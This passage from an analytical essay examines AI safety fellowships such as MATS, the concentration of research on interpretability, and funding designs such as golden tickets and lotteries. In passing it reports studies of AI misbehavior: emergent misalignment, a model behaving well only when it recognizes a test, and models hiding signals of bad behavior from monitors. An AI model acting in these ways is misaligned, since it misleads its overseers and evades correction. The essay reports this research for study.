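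The ratings are also a limited measure. Mentors tended to give a fellow similar marks on all four qualities, so they seem to have recorded one general impression. That impression could easily depend on whether the fellow liked the mentor's project. The four qualities also don't include research taste. A fellow who spent the summer showing that the mentor's agenda had a serious flaw might have done the most useful work in the cohort, but it is hard to guess how the mentor would rate them.

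### How much choice fellows have over projects

The last link in the chain, in which fellows choose their projects, varies more than the others. Many mentors narrow the choice considerably before a fellow arrives. The streams listed on MATS's *Autumn 2026* page range from ones where the mentor assigns the direction to ones where the fellow can propose almost anything within a broad subject:

- In a stream that builds tests of defensive cybersecurity, the mentors assign the direction and fellows have "significant tactical freedom" in how to pursue it.
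- A stream on scheming, in which AI models pretend to share their developers' aims, has a general direction that the mentors set in advance.
- Two of the biosecurity streams give fellows a short list of projects to discuss.
- Another biosecurity mentor gives fellows wide latitude to come up with their own project, subject to the mentor's agreement, and is open to ideas the mentor has not thought of.

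Anthropic's stream inside MATS works much like the company's own fellowship. Mentors and fellows can both pitch ideas at the start. Fellows then have about a week to try out projects before they submit their preferences, and from the second week they work under the person who pitched the project. In summer 2026, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organizations pitched projects, so fellows could compare far more ideas than one mentor would have had. According to MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team* page, most fellows will work on projects that fit into their mentors' ongoing research.

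A new researcher can learn a lot from a project that someone else has designed. With only 12 weeks, a fellow who spends the first five looking for a question may not finish anything. Even in the agent foundations stream, which is much more theoretical, the mentor in summer 2026 aimed to settle on a topic by the second week, according to MATS. But fellows who work on projects designed by others get less practice at choosing a problem from scratch, which is a large part of research taste. The extension gives them more opportunity to practice this, since by then MATS expects them to work with a high degree of autonomy.

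Fellows have a larger choice earlier, when they decide which streams to apply to. They can apply to any number of streams within the tracks they advance in, so they can try for several quite different agendas. For most fellows, this choice probably affects what they work on more than their choice of project within a stream.

### What alumni do, and what they credit

MATS reports that three quarters of its pre-2026 alumni work in the field and that about 10% of alumni have co-founded AI safety organizations. Fellows have helped produce more than 220 papers with over 19,000 citations, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. Some alumni have returned as mentors, much as Mark Adams returned to teach the phage course.

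Selection could explain much of these impressive figures. Most of the people MATS admits already want to work on AI safety, and in summer 2026 only about one applicant in 18 got an offer.

Marius Hobbhahn, a MATS alumnus who heads Apollo Research, an alignment organization in London, says Apollo almost certainly would not exist without MATS. Founders need to know and trust one another, and at MATS they could watch each other's research for months without committing to anything. This account is more convincing than general praise because it identifies what MATS provided, although MATS chose the quotation for a page advertising the program.

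In the 2024 survey, 72 alumni replied, or 46% of those from the first four programs. Of the respondents, 63% had met a research collaborator through MATS. They valued the other fellows slightly more than the mentors, with 82% calling their peers the most valuable part of the program or a significant part of its value, compared with 72% for mentorship. Seventy-eight percent said a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Including "possibly" makes this count generous, because respondents could choose it even if they thought MATS was unlikely to have made the difference.

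A survey from the third quarter of 2025 had 123 respondents. MATS counted what they credited for the program's effect on them:

| What alumni credited | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| A stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from a mentor | 21 |
| Individual support from MATS staff | 13 |

Skills got more mentions than any other single answer, but the résumé, connections and reference together got 75 mentions, more than twice as many as skills. As with the CeMENT workshop for young economists, much of the benefit may be career help.

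Both surveys probably make MATS look better than it is, because alumni who left the field or had a bad time had less reason to reply. Applicants on the summer 2026 waiting list would make a good comparison group, because mentors liked them nearly as much as they liked the fellows who got in.

Some respondents in 2024 described drawbacks. One thought the program had cost them experience as an engineer. Another would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS, and was less than 70% sure that this was a good thing. Another respondent thought the most valuable part was "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers". This was meant as praise, but someone worried that the program narrows fellows' thinking could see it as a drawback.

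## Whether the fellowships have narrowed alignment research

People inside the field have worried for years that alignment researchers think too much alike. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed people in AI safety about the mistakes the field had made. Common answers were that the field had been too insular, and that its members did too little independent thinking and relied too much on theoretical argument. The interviewees were not a representative sample, but their answers suggest that not everyone who wants more variety in the field wants more theory.

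### What the critics object to

Celia Ford criticized alignment research as insular in *The perils of AI safety's insularity* (Transformer, December 2025). Until recently most academics dismissed alignment as a fringe subject, and academic publishing was too slow for people who expected powerful AI soon. So alignment researchers built their own training programs, funding and online forums. Ford grants that this made them fast, but objects that people with other training no longer check their ideas. She warns that researchers and funders who share friends, partners and offices in London and the San Francisco Bay Area may mistake groupthink for truth and crowd into a few subjects.

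Her most specific evidence concerns mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behavior from its internal components. Academics who study language processing have complained that newcomers to this work ignore mainstream venues and so reinvent existing methods. If they are right, the newcomers are overlooking older methods that would serve their own aims. But Ford blames the field's donors and social circle at least as much as its fellowships.

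*Intellectual diversity in AI safety* offers a simpler explanation. A small number of people drew everyone else's attention to the subject. As a result, many newcomers started from the same picture of how AI would develop and are likely to make the same mistakes.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who favors theoretical work, objects to the kind of problem newcomers learn to choose. In a 2024 discussion of *Talent needs in technical AI safety*, he called experimental work on current models "streetlighting", after the man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because he can see there. Such work is easier than theory, gets quicker feedback and attracts more money. In his view it also avoids the hard part, because researchers mostly search language models for things people already understand, using methods that would fail on an AI that invented concepts new to humanity. He wanted the field to move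 a lot of money from existing experimental work to promising newcomers who would work on the core problem independently.

Another participant replied that problems become easy to study only after someone does the work to make them so. They guessed that 100 to 1,000 people worldwide worked on interpretability full time, and said many questions hadn't been tried because the field had too few researchers. They also expected the most useful research to start with a simple experiment that gave an unexpected result.

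This disagreement is about which problems matter, so counting projects cannot settle it. If Benson-Tilsen is right, a field with fifty experimental agendas could still be narrow.

Critics also complain that nearly all the fellowships train researchers, when the field also needs managers, policy specialists, advocates and founders. Employers may treat a fellowship as evidence of commitment, so people admitted for their research ability can later get these other jobs ahead of people who would do them better. Employers can reply that teaching a researcher to manage is easier than teaching a manager the technical work. MATS partly agrees with the critics. Its *Find your fit in AI safety research* describes the bottleneck in AI safety as "increasingly organizational", and the program opened a track for founders in 2026. But this complaint has little to do with which approaches researchers pursue.

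### The case for the fellowships

MATS anticipated the main criticism, that fellowships narrow alignment research. When it chose mentors for winter 2023–24, it considered the "exploration value" of their agendas, including whether any could lead to a new paradigm if the field turned out to need one. With about 60 fellows in a cohort and about 500 technical researchers in the whole field, it also worried that it might unintentionally steer the field by backing too many mentors with one style of research.

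A rough calculation shows how large that effect could be. Suppose 125 of 500 researchers (25%) work on interpretability, and a cohort of 60 joins them, 44% of whom work on it too. The share in the field rises to 27%. After five such cohorts it would be 32%, if everyone stayed and kept the same subject. The tilt therefore matters mainly if it lasts several years.

The mentors that winter covered ten agendas, including cooperation between AI systems and mathematical proofs of safety, but the fellows were less evenly spread. According to MATS, 44% worked on interpretability, 18% on evaluations and demonstrations of what models can do, and 17% on oversight and control. Only 8% worked on agent foundations and 3% on formal verification. A program can therefore support speculative agendas while most of its fellows work on other things.

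But even a few people can start a new line of research. According to MATS, work connected with the winter 2025 cohort includes the discovery of "emergent misalignment". The fellow Daniel Tan and seven co-authors trained a model to write insecure computer code without telling the user. The model then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and asserted that AI should enslave humans. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists 17 papers and posts on this new agenda, all published within about a year. The experiment was simple and its result unexpected, although Benson-Tilsen could fairly point out that it is one more experiment on a language model.

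Alumni have also started their own organizations to pursue new agendas. For example, Apollo Research evaluates AI companies' models from outside, and its head credits MATS with the organization's existence.

Defenders also argue that most people should work where they can quickly find out that they are wrong. A researcher can spend months on an idea that won't work, and an experiment with a clear result limits the wasted time. This is a good reason to give experiments most of the effort, but it isn't enough to decide whether theory should get 10% or 30%.

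### Interpretability at MATS

Interpretability makes a good test of both sides because it was the most popular approach at MATS, and a leading team later gave up its most ambitious version. The available figures use different measures:

| Cohort | What the figure counts | Interpretability's share |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Final projects | About 20% (mechanistic only) |
| Winter 2023–24 | Fellows | 44% |
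| Winter 2023–24 | Talks | 52% (37% mechanistic) |
| Summer 2024 | Planned share of fellows' research | 35% |
| Summer 2026 | Streams in the empirical track | 24% (8 of 34) |

The share of mechanistic work appears to have nearly doubled between summer 2023 and the following winter. Much of that winter's total came from one mentor, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. He had 10 of the 63 fellows, more than a third of the roughly 28 who worked on interpretability. He chose them from 30 people who had started a month of remote training with him, so he also taught the method to people who didn't get a place.

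In 2024, after that cohort, MATS concluded that mechanistic interpretability was overrepresented, though it did not say the approach was failing. It decided to shift places to evaluations, oversight and control, even though many applicants and would-be mentors still wanted to work on interpretability. For summer 2024, it planned to raise the share of oversight and control from 17% to 27%, and MATS says it also recruited at least four governance mentors for that cohort. It deliberately reduced interpretability's share again in winter 2024–25.

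The 2026 figure comes from MATS's analysis of that summer's selection, which sorted empirical streams by subject. It counts streams, which can have one fellow or ten, and leaves out Nanda's, which has its own selection process. With his stream included, the share would be 9 of 35, or 26%. The proportion of fellows working on interpretability may be somewhat higher, but a substantial fall since winter 2023–24 seems likely. Applicants had not lost interest in the subject, since the eight interpretability streams drew almost as many applicants as the thirteen control and oversight streams.

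This was a change of emphasis within one style of research, since interpretability, evaluations and control all rely mainly on experiments with existing models. Control and oversight now make up 38% of the empirical streams, not far below interpretability's old share of fellows. The change should please anyone who worried about dependence on a single technique, but it does little to address Benson-Tilsen's worry.

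### Google DeepMind changes course

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) described how his team had given up on fully reverse-engineering neural networks. Much of his account concerns sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks meant to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few concepts people can recognize. If one worked perfectly, researchers could read off what a model was representing at any moment.

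The team spent much of 2024 on these tools. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team had judged them by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activity using few concepts. The scores improved, but nobody knew how good a score had to be for the tool to be useful. The team learned more when it tried the autoencoders on practical tasks. It had predicted, for example, that a classifier built from these concepts would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The tools were still good for discovering unexpected things inside a model, but the team decided they did not justify the field's level of investment.

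The team now prefers practical tasks that stand in for a real safety problem, and tries the simplest method first. Its leading example is work by Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Misbehavior in Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%, because the model was good at recognizing tests and behaved well when it did. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to this recognition, and when they subtracted it, misbehavior rose to about 8%. They had derived the best such direction, or "steering vector", from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

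When MATS asked mentors about the largest effect of their mentoring, one named "the whole line of steering vectors" from an earlier cohort. That mentor had a stake in the answer, and others might have found the method anyway. But if the claim is even partly true, MATS, which sent so many people into interpretability, also helped develop a simpler alternative to that field's most fashionable tool.

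Google DeepMind's retreat was only partial. Its team still works with models' internals and calls complete reverse-engineering "one bet among several". The team also considered whether too many people were pursuing that bet, but found it hard to tell.

Leo Gao of OpenAI soon defended the ambitious version in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compared partial methods to hunting for a software bug by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a proper debugger. In 2022, researchers needed over two dozen components with 64 channels each to explain one simple behavior. Gao reported that his group could explain behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, though the comparison is inexact because his group trained new models that were easier to interpret. He also conceded that every existing technique scored zero on the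 strictest tests available.

Some researchers wanted neither version. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues that both miss something important, and *The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that if a method must beat simple baselines to stay in use, researchers will keep whatever scores well, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model.

### Herding, correction or both

There was probably some herding, with people choosing a subject partly because others had. Google DeepMind's team admits that interpretability researchers, including its own, share a bias toward exciting and complicated techniques. It also expects curiosity-driven basic science to attract more people than its value justifies, because researchers enjoy it. In the year to November 2025, Arb Research counted 44 papers and posts on sparse autoencoders and similar methods, twice as many as on control. Some of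 the 44 may report failures, and others must have been under way before the disappointing results appeared.

In the discussion under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a longtime skeptic called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and blamed a culture of genius worship. The critic had left interpretability off a list of unsolved safety problems in 2021, which suggests this was not just hindsight. But the episode does not show that the approach was worthless. The DeepMind team credits it with real but partial progress, and researchers could hardly have learned the limits of sparse autoencoders without building some.

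MATS also began to correct this concentration early. It decided to cut back on interpretability about a year and a half before Google DeepMind's team announced its change of direction. So MATS probably added to the boom in 2023 and then worked against it. Nanda, whose stream had contributed much to the concentration, led the DeepMind team's later change.

A correction can narrow the field again if everyone follows the same advice. Another participant in the discussion of Google DeepMind's change complained that whole areas of the field no longer try to solve alignment and settle for small reductions in risk. Someone replied that nearly all progress in the world comes from small improvements, and that many researchers think these can reduce the risk substantially. In interpretability, at least, not everyone changed direction, since Gao's group and others were still pursuing full understanding.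 A reader of Gao's article welcomed OpenAI and Google DeepMind taking different approaches.

### What researchers worked on in 2025

Arb Research's review is the most detailed recent count of alignment work by approach. It covers December 2024 to November 2025 and sorts papers and posts into research agendas. Adding up its entries gives the following totals:

| Kind of work | Agendas | Papers and posts | Share |
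|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping, monitoring and controlling models, mostly without looking inside | 25 | 222 | 29% |
| Interpretability | 14 | 202 | 26% |
| Evaluations | 12 | 183 | 24% |
| Theory, including agent foundations | 9 | 65 | 8% |
| Systems of many AIs, or the values of many people | 6 | 62 | 8% |
| Using AI to supervise or explain AI | 5 | 25 | 3% |
| Systems that are safe by construction | 3 | 13 | 2% |

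The totals are rough. Some work appears under more than one agenda, and the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry. A reader also found that three entries had invented titles, although their links were correct. Arb Research says the table mostly captures work that is easy to write up as a paper, so theory and early ideas are probably more common than it suggests.

The number of papers on a topic is also a poor guide to how many people work on it. The review estimates that more than 500 full-time staff, mostly at AI companies, improve models by repeatedly adjusting their outputs, but it lists only 18 papers and posts on that work.

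The field had clearly not shrunk to one approach, but the three largest categories, which mostly cover work on current models, account for 79% of the total. Theory and safety by construction together account for 10%, close to the 11% of MATS fellows who worked on agent foundations or formal verification in winter 2023–24. By this comparison, MATS was not much narrower than the field. MATS may follow the field, it may have shaped the field, or the same employers and donors may influence both.

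The agendas are less evenly spread when sorted by the problem they address. The website of the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists 24 agendas that could help with specifying human values, but only 6 that address corrigibility, which means getting an AI to accept correction or shutdown. A long list of agendas can therefore leave an important problem with few people working on it, though six good agendas might be enough for corrigibility.

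A count for one year can't show that a field has narrowed. The MATS figures come closest to a time series, and they suggest that dependence on interpretability has fallen since early 2024. MATS has also broadened its subjects. It says it had separate tracks for governance and strategy and for agency by winter 2024–25, and biosecurity followed in 2026. We can't tell from any of these figures whether individual fellows' research taste narrowed during the program.

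### Employers, funders and the models themselves

Fellowships are only one influence on what people study. A reader of the report on MATS's winter 2023–24 cohort argued that the fellows' interests resulted from how the program chose mentors and fellows. For comparison, the reader cited ERA, another fellowship, where two thirds of the fellows were going to work on governance. Programs clearly do have a choice, but they can only offer approaches that someone is willing to teach. MATS had invited seven governance and strategy researchers to mentor in summer 2023, and only one was interested.

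Employers affect the choice as well. The winter 2023–24 fellows most wanted Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI at a career fair. MATS attributed this to the companies' leading teams in the fellows' subjects, especially interpretability and oversight. The reader suspected that people also chose those subjects because they wanted to work at the companies. Both explanations are probably true, and either would favor approaches that companies hire for.

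ARM Fund's *The case for independent AI safety funding* argues that AI companies favor research that suits their strengths, such as overseeing large models, and neglect alignment theory and interpretability on small models. ARM Fund stands to benefit from this conclusion, and Gao's work on small models at OpenAI is a counterexample. The Google DeepMind team denies that it changed course to prove its usefulness to Google, but it does consider its access to the newest models and their training data when choosing projects. A company can therefore influence research without giving orders, because some projects are much easier there.

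A small group of donors funds the work done outside the companies. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million into work on transformative AI since January 2024, according to Transformer. Coefficient is also the main funder of Transformer, which published Ford's criticism, and it paid for Arb Research's review. A donor that pays for criticism of its own influence is not trying to silence dissent, but a field with one very large donor still depends heavily on that donor's judgment. The total doesn't show how Coefficient divided the money among approaches.

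Funders' preferences also affect the fellowships. The number of places at MATS depends on how much money it raises, and MATS acknowledges that the amount depends partly on how enthusiastic funders are about its mentors. After the winter 2023–24 program, 42 fellows, about three quarters of the cohort, asked the same fund for money to continue their research, and it supported 30 of them. What fellows worked on next therefore depended partly on one fund's view of their plans.

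Mild preferences can add up over several steps. Suppose a newcomer with an unusual agenda needs a mentor, a grant and a job, and has a 20% lower chance of getting each than someone with a popular agenda. The newcomer is then about half as likely to get all three (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51), though nobody at any step is very biased. A study of any one step would find only a small effect.

Academic researchers respond to similar incentives. In a passage that Ford quotes, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe explained why some academics had taken up mechanistic interpretability: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Braun complains more seriously in *Dan Braun's Shortform* that job and funding incentives discourage ambitious research.

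Some of the change since 2023 happened because the models changed. Newer models show hints of scheming and can detect when someone is testing them, which earlier models did not do. Researchers could only speculate about how to handle such behavior until a model displayed it. The growth of evaluations and control may therefore be a sensible response to new opportunities, which a fellowship that kept its 2023 mix of subjects would have missed.

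MATS probably did more to amplify interpretability's popularity than to create it. It controlled how many fellows each mentor got, and at different times it used that control to increase and to reduce interpretability's share of fellows. It had much less control over who wanted to mentor, who was hiring and what the newest models could do.

### When there is little time

The Google DeepMind team had another reason for its change. In late 2025, a year ago, it thought artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) might well arrive within two to five years, and it especially valued work that would be useful by then.

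This is a serious argument against slow research. Suppose a theoretical agenda needs eight years and there is a 10% chance of having that long. Even if it would certainly succeed in that time, it has only a 10% chance of helping. A practical method with a 20% chance of working next year would be better.

But having little time also makes a shared mistake harder to repair. Suppose everyone adopts a practical method with a hidden flaw, and outsiders would need four years to find the flaw and get an alternative working. The field would recover if it had ten years, but not if it had only three. Delbrück's group was wrong about lysogeny for several years, but accepting it in 1950 instead of 1946 did no terrible harm.

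Short timelines are therefore an argument against slow approaches and against relying on a single fast one. If little time is left, researchers need to already be working on several approaches that could produce results soon and would fail for different reasons.

Different practical methods may share a weakness. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* pointed out that many of them find a signal of bad behavior and then optimize against it, which rewards models for hiding the signal. Methods that look inside a model and methods that read its written reasoning could both fail this way. The commenter hoped that a deeper understanding of models would be harder to evade, and that possibility is a reason to keep some people on ambitious work even now.

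The same commenter thought AI systems might do much of the research. If so, an agenda that would take people ten years could take far less time, provided someone had first worked out what the AI systems should do. This weakens the argument against theory but doesn't remove it, because people would still need to check the results, and a theory without quick tests is hard to check.

### How far the history applies

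The phage group and the interpretability community were both small, and their members met often in a few places and cared a great deal about the opinions of a few admired people. In each case a leader then changed his mind in public, Delbrück about lysogeny and Nanda about reverse-engineering.

The comparison works less well for the measures that researchers in each field shared. Phage workers could get the number they wanted by counting plaques, but researchers could not tell from sparse autoencoders' scores whether the tools would help with safety. Groups could therefore compete to improve their scores without learning much about that.

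Alignment researchers also lack a decisive experiment like Lwoff's, which persuaded Delbrück. Nobody can yet test whether a safeguard will hold for an AI more capable than today's systems. Researchers can find out that a tool is disappointing, as Google DeepMind's team did, but a mistaken assumption about future systems could go uncorrected for much longer.

Universities are alignment's closest equivalent to the Paris group that corrected Delbrück's group. They have their own students and standards, but they often lack computing power and access to the newest models. Some of their researchers have also taken up the subjects most popular in the fellowships. Companies with different strategies can check each other to some extent, as Google DeepMind and OpenAI do on interpretability, but they employ people from the same small community.

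Phages also changed little from decade to decade, whereas AI models change within months. A new model can make a neglected question easy to study, so alignment researchers may move beyond a narrow agenda without help from outsiders. A new model can also make their best method useless before they finish testing it.

Delbrück's students all did the same experiments with the same phages, whereas MATS fellows join dozens of streams, and two fellows may have almost no methods in common. Delbrück's course could directly teach all its students the same research taste, but a modern fellowship influences the field mainly through how many people it places with each mentor.

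## Program designs that keep several approaches alive

Organizers who want a fellowship to protect an unusual approach can start by changing which mentors get fellows. They can also recruit different people, pay for longer projects, leave some choices to chance, or let someone else choose.

### Places for mentors who divide the advisors

MATS already accepts some mentors with middling average ratings. A stricter rule would reserve, say, 8 of 80 places for mentors whom at least one advisor rated 9 or 10 and others rated low. The program would have to fill those places even in years when its staff found no candidate very appealing.

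The argument for this rule is that a field may get most of its benefit from the best agenda it supports. Suppose it already has one sure to be worth 7. Another agenda worth 7 adds nothing. A more divisive one might be worth 10 or 3, with equal chances. It averages only 6.5, but half the time it beats the existing agenda by 3, so adding it gains the field 1.5 on average. This assumes that the advisors disagree because nobody can tell how the agenda will turn out. If half of them have misunderstood it, or one is a friend of the mentor, their disagreement means much less.

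Some research funders already let a single reviewer overrule the average rating. *Wildcard in the review panel* (Feliciani, 2026) describes the "golden ticket", which lets a reviewer pick one proposal per call for direct funding. Under the rules in the Danish Villum Foundation's *Villum Experiment selection process* (2025), three reviewers independently rate each anonymous application, and each reviewer may cast one decisive vote. The foundation tries to fund every application that gets such a vote, as long as the applicant's CV passes a final check.

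There is little evidence yet on whether golden tickets lead to better research. CFA's *A study of the influence of blind peer review* describes a Villum-funded project to find out. When choosing between hypothetical proposals, biomedical researchers tend to prefer ones that divide reviewers, although funding agencies usually decide by the average score.

A bad choice of mentor mostly hurts the fellow, who needs a finished project and a good reference. A program could limit the damage by giving mentors admitted by golden ticket only one or two fellows each, and by not letting advisors vote for their own colleagues. But a golden ticket can't help an approach that no advisor likes, which is a limitation if a dozen advisors all come from the same community.

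### Recruiting from other fields and backing theory

Three smaller programs look for people or ideas that the large fellowships might miss. Principles of Intelligence, formerly PIBBSS, recruits researchers who study intelligent behavior in brains, ecosystems or economies, and pairs them with alignment mentors for three months. Its first cohort, in 2022, had 20 fellows and 14 mentors. About five fellows were philosophers, and most of the others came from physics, neuroscience and biology.

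PIBBSS judged that 6 to 10 of the 20 participants made interesting progress, and that the program made a significant difference to 12 participants, many of whom had known little or nothing about alignment. These are the organizers' own judgments, but selection is less likely to explain these results than those at MATS.

Recruiting outsiders also caused problems. The fellows wrote up too little of their work during the program, partly because they aimed for full papers out of academic habit. Those who wanted to apply a field such as evolutionary biology to the training of current models needed more machine learning than the program managed to teach them.

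By its third cohort, in 2024, PIBBSS had moved closer to the mainstream. The fellows were more senior, their work was nearer to publication, and about half of the 12 projects concerned language models. Matthew Clarke, who came from biomedical research, studied sparse autoencoders and found that the concepts they identify often appear together, although researchers had assumed they were independent. His finding was useful, but it contributed to what was then the field's most popular approach. The organizers planned a better balance between technical and theoretical work for later cohorts. A program that recruits for variety can evidently lose some of it when its organizers also want publishable results and closer ties to the field.

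AI Safety Camp gets a variety of approaches by having people with some research experience propose the projects. The organizers then help them recruit teams, which work online for three months. According to AI Safety Camp's *11th edition*, the early 2026 camp had 27 public projects, and team members worked 10 hours a week. In early 2025, AI Safety Camp estimated that two organizers could run 25 projects for about $61,000, with most participants unpaid. That is roughly what three MATS fellows now receive in stipends over three months.

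The best evidence on the camp's results is Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which tracked 101 people from three online camps. Afterward, 21 of them published on AI for the first time, not counting their camp projects. Arb Research looked more closely at their backgrounds and concluded that eight had plausibly changed careers because of the camp. It estimated that 5 to 10% of participants become safety researchers who otherwise would not have, at a cost of perhaps $12,000 to $30,000 each. With only 101 people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 15%, and there was no comparison group. The camp commissioned the assessment, and Arb Research's directors are camp alumni.

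AI Safety Camp's openness to unconventional approaches makes it harder to fund. Austin Chen, a donor, gave a small amount but hesitated to give more, partly because he did not support its projects on pausing or stopping AI development. There were only about five such projects a year, but a donor who dislikes one approach may withhold money from the whole camp. Another donor, a former participant, wanted the camp to filter projects more strictly because newcomers can't easily tell which directions are worthwhile. In its appeal for the next edition, the camp said it would check each project's research assumptions more rigorously. This should protect newcomers from weak projects, but it could also exclude ideas whose assumptions merely look odd.

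Iliad focuses on theory. It selects applicants for mathematical strength and teaches them subjects such as learning theory, agent foundations and interpretability. According to Iliad's *Announcing: Iliad Intensive + Iliad Fellowship*, its course and fellowship grew out of a joint residency with PIBBSS. Its students may well end up with tastes similar to each other's, but few other fellowships teach those tastes.

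| | PIBBSS | AI Safety Camp | Iliad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks for | Researchers from other disciplines, usually with a PhD or close to one | People with project ideas, and newcomers to join their teams | Strong mathematicians, physicists and theoretical computer scientists |
| Format | 3 months with a mentor, in person | 3 months in a team, online and part-time | Course of 3 to 4 weeks; separate 3-month fellowship |
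| Latest terms | About 20 fellows in Cape Town, at $3,000 a month plus housing | 27 public projects | $5,000 toward travel and housing for the course |
| Record | More than 73 alumni since 2022 | 43 jobs and 10 new organizations by early 2025, by its own count | First course in April 2026 |

PIBBSS began its Cape Town cohort last month, and Iliad ran courses in September, October and November. Iliad is too new for anyone to know what its students will work on. The other two programs have produced researchers and some unusual projects, but neither has yet shown that any current approach exists because of it.

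### Years of money and little supervision

Three months is too short for many theoretical projects, and a theorist who has to show results in that time will probably choose questions that yield results that quickly. In the 2024 discussion of MATS's report on talent needs, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen wanted funders to support bright, motivated newcomers for about three years, without asking for a plan and with little evaluation. Someone who helps run MATS doubted that this would work, because newcomers without mentors would lack feedback on their ideas, help when they got stuck, and sometimes access to the newest models.

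PIBBSS's first cohort supports this objection. Fellows with little research experience had a harder time, even with mentors, and would have benefited from more structure. Afterward the organizers became less willing to accept people without graduate-level experience.

The MATS respondent suggested doctoral programs as a compromise because they offer a supervisor and three to five years of funding, enough time to try two or more risky agendas. Critics answered that students need publications and so drift toward whatever reviewers like. Benson-Tilsen knew something about a dozen or so of the academics on one list of AI safety supervisors, and he guessed that only one or two of them would happily support a student who was really exploring. He wanted funders to say outright that academic success was not the purpose of the money.

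Two-year research posts are another compromise. Principles of Intelligence, which now calls itself PrincInt, advertised some jointly with the Fields Institute in Toronto, offering mentors and a salary of 70,000 to 90,000 Canadian dollars. But the posts were for mathematics that could help explain neural networks, so anyone who took one had already accepted much of a research agenda.

Long stipends are expensive. Arb Research estimated that one grantmaker, the Long-Term Future Fund, spent about $80,000 a year to support an AI safety researcher. At that rate, three years would cost about $240,000, roughly as much as three-month stipends for a dozen MATS fellows.

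Evidence from Austria suggests that money spent on a risky project isn't necessarily wasted if the project fails. The Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas program pays for up to two years of speculative research and tells applicants in advance that failure is acceptable. Vingre's *Funding high-risk research* reports that about a quarter of the grant winners did not achieve their original objectives, but most had no trouble publishing something, such as a new method or an unexpected finding. However, these researchers had convinced a jury that their ideas were plausible, so we can infer little from their record about how a recent graduate would do alone.

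Long stipends are therefore better suited to people who have already completed a fellowship or a doctorate. A funder could also pay an experienced critic to meet the researcher every month or two. If the critic had no say over renewing the stipend, the researcher would get feedback without having to please the critic.

### Lotteries among qualified applicants

In a partial lottery, reviewers first reject the applications that aren't good enough, and winners are then drawn at random from the rest. The idea is that reviewers can usually tell a strong application from a weak one, but can't reliably tell the 30th best from the 40th.

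The Volkswagen Foundation used a lottery to award some of the grants in "Experiment!", a German program that funded risky research with up to €120,000 per grant. Knoke's *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum* describes the procedure used from 2017. A jury chose the best 15 to 20 proposals from a shortlist. The foundation then put all the eligible proposals into a drum, including the jury's choices, and drew the same number by lot. In the first round, the jury directly approved 17 of 594 applications, and 85 went into the drum, according to the foundation's *Give Chance a Chance*.

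In both the jury's group and the lottery's, 60% of the researchers produced publications, and the numbers of articles and patent applications were similar. The jury's group should have done better if the jury could pick out the best of the eligible proposals. But the comparison is small, since the program made only 183 grants in total. Even with 90 in each group, chance could have hidden a difference of about 14 percentage points. Publication counts may also miss the rare, very important result that such a program is meant to produce.

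The lottery also helped small subjects. DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025) summarizes a talk by Ulrike Bischler, who ran the program. Under ordinary review, large fields had won grants roughly in proportion to their applications, but small fields had won less than their share, perhaps because few jury members knew those subjects well enough to argue for them. Small fields came closer to their proportional share once the lottery began.

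In Britain, the lottery seems to have changed who applied. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) describes a scheme for small grants in the humanities and social sciences. Since 2022, the academy's fellows have only checked whether applications are good enough, and a lottery has chosen which of the roughly 60% that pass get money. Applications rose from about 600 a round to over 1,100. *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...* (Thomas, Barnett and Emond, 2025) compares the scheme with two of the academy's fellowships and attributes about 500 extra applicants a year to the change.

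The share of awards going to researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 11% to 17%. But their share of applications had also risen, from 13% to 19%, so most of the gain came from more of them applying. A fellowship that used a lottery might similarly get more applications from people with unusual research agendas, if they apply only when they think they have a fair chance. Reading the extra applications would use up some of the time the lottery saved.

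A more mixed group of people can still have similar taste in research. The Austrian program provides better evidence on ideas because it also draws lots among the proposals its jury accepts. Vingre reports that funding there depended less on applicants' citation counts and more on whether their earlier work was novel and interdisciplinary. Project results also varied more than in conventional programs. But the program hides applicants' names in the first round and asks for risky ideas, so the lottery may explain only part of these differences. CoARA's *Assessment lotteries*, a guide for research organizations, still describes the effects of lotteries as largely unknown.

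Some funders hold a lottery first and review only the applications drawn. *Lottery before peer review* (2025) estimates that this costs 68% less than ordinary review. The method would appeal to a fellowship with thousands of applicants, but it would also reject most of the best applications unread.

A lottery can't restore variety that the initial screening has removed. Suppose 100 people apply for 30 places and 20 of them have an unusual agenda. If the judges consider all 100 qualified, a lottery gives the unusual group 6 places on average. If the judges pass everyone else but only 5 of the 20, the group gets fewer than 2 on average.

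Lotteries are harder to use for fellowships than for grants, because a mentor has to work with the winner for months. Mentors could choose their clear favorites and use a lottery only for the other applicants they would accept. That would also reduce the advantage of having connections. MATS found that references from AI safety organizations predicted admission better than other references did.

### Separate money and separate judges

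The Pasteur group in Paris could keep working on lysogeny because it did not need the approval of Delbrück's group. To reproduce that independence, alignment would need centers that raise their own money and choose their own people.

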